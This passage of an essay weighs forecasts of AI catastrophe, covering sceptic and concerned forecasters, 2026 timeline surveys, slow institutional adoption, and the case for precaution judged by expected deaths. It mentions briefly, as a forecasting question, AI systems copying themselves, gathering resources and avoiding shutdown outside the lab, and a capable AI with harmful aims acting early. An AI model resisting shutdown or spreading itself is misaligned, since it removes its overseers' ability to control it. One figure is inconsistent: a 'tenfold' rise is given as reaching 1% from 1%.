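Both groups also accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that AI would kill everyone, given that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was extraordinary to claim that humanity would go on surviving alongside something smarter than itself. Both have a point, because neither outcome has a precedent. Humanity's long survival is weak evidence about a danger that didn't exist before, but a sceptic can reasonably use it against the view that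 humanity is fragile in general.

The groups also multiplied probabilities to reach opposite conclusions. Sceptics argued, as Shermer does, that catastrophe is improbable because many things must go wrong for it to happen, while concerned participants argued that survival is improbable because it requires many things to go right. These conclusions can't both be correct, and each calculation leaves out other ways of reaching the outcome it makes look improbable, such as a second route to disaster or a second line of defence.

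Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. For a typical pair, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates of catastrophe. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but were willing to learn from demonstrations.

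Readers of the institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, disagreed about who had the burden of proof. One thought the concerned group did, because they had to explain why the future would be different, while the sceptics could point to the historical record. Another answered that nobody earns credit for defending a harder position, and that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The second point is true, but it applies equally to long arguments that a particular safety plan will work.

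The superforecasters' skill is a weak reason to prefer their number. Most evidence of that skill comes from questions whose answers were known within two years, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades. Much of the disagreement was also about speed. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics' median probability for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned participants' was 40%.

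### Forecasts in 2026

More recent forecasts have moved towards faster and larger change. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel that included experts and superforecasters about AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

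The panel also placed AI on a scale of historical importance, which in effect meant choosing a reference class. In mid-2025 superforecasters most often compared AI's likely impact by 2040 to that of a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Nine months later they most often chose "technology of the century", such as electricity. Experts now give a 35% chance that AI will belong with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. These estimates cover both good and bad impact, so they don't directly measure the risk of catastrophe. But the last two categories are the ones in which 200 years of steady growth would be a poor guide to the future.

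Forecasters who build detailed models of AI progress expect it much sooner, and their dates shift more. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. In November the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

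Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and institutions to set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier used electricity as a precedent. Factories took about 40 years after the first power stations to gain much from it, largely because their owners had to reorganise the work.

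This is a good reason to doubt that capable AI will transform hospitals or courts within a year or two, but a weaker reason to doubt a catastrophe. Factory owners could take their time because electricity did nothing until they installed it, whereas a capable AI system with harmful aims might act before most institutions had adopted it. AI companies, where such a system would first appear, are also unusually quick to adopt AI. Still, slow adoption would limit what an AI could control and give people time to prepare. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and strengthening it makes sense whether or not they are right about the pace of adoption.

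### Belief and precaution

A person can think a catastrophe is unlikely and still want strong precautions against it. One sceptic in the 2023 study wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of a disaster killing most of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The evening before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management was aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers couldn't prove that the seals would fail, but a delay would have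 done far less harm than the accident, so the burden of proof belonged to the people who wanted to launch.

Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so even at that rate they have several serious accidents a year. The comparison is hard to apply to AI because it isn't clear what would count as one flight. A limit of 1 in 10 million for each new system would allow much more total risk than the same limit for the whole century.

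An obvious objection is that anyone could stop any activity by claiming that it might destroy the world. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is true of most published estimates, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks those estimates come from the wrong reference class. Ord and colleagues gave a better answer when they discussed dropping a pencil, which is that a worry deserves this treatment only if it has a plausible mechanism. Parts of the AI catastrophe argument meet that condition.

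Taking a risk seriously doesn't show that a particular precaution is worthwhile. A commenter on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* objects that even if AI risk were important, it would not be a good target for intervention. That depends on the precaution and on the probability of catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, a 0.12% chance of extinction means about 10 million expected deaths, and a 20% chance means 1.6 billion. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk but delay new medicines, causing five million deaths. At 0.12% it would save about one million lives in expectation, so the sceptic should reject it, but at 20% it would save 160 million, which would justify it. A programme of safety testing that reduced the risk by the same amount, but delayed the medicines only slightly and caused 10,000 deaths, would be worthwhile at either probability.
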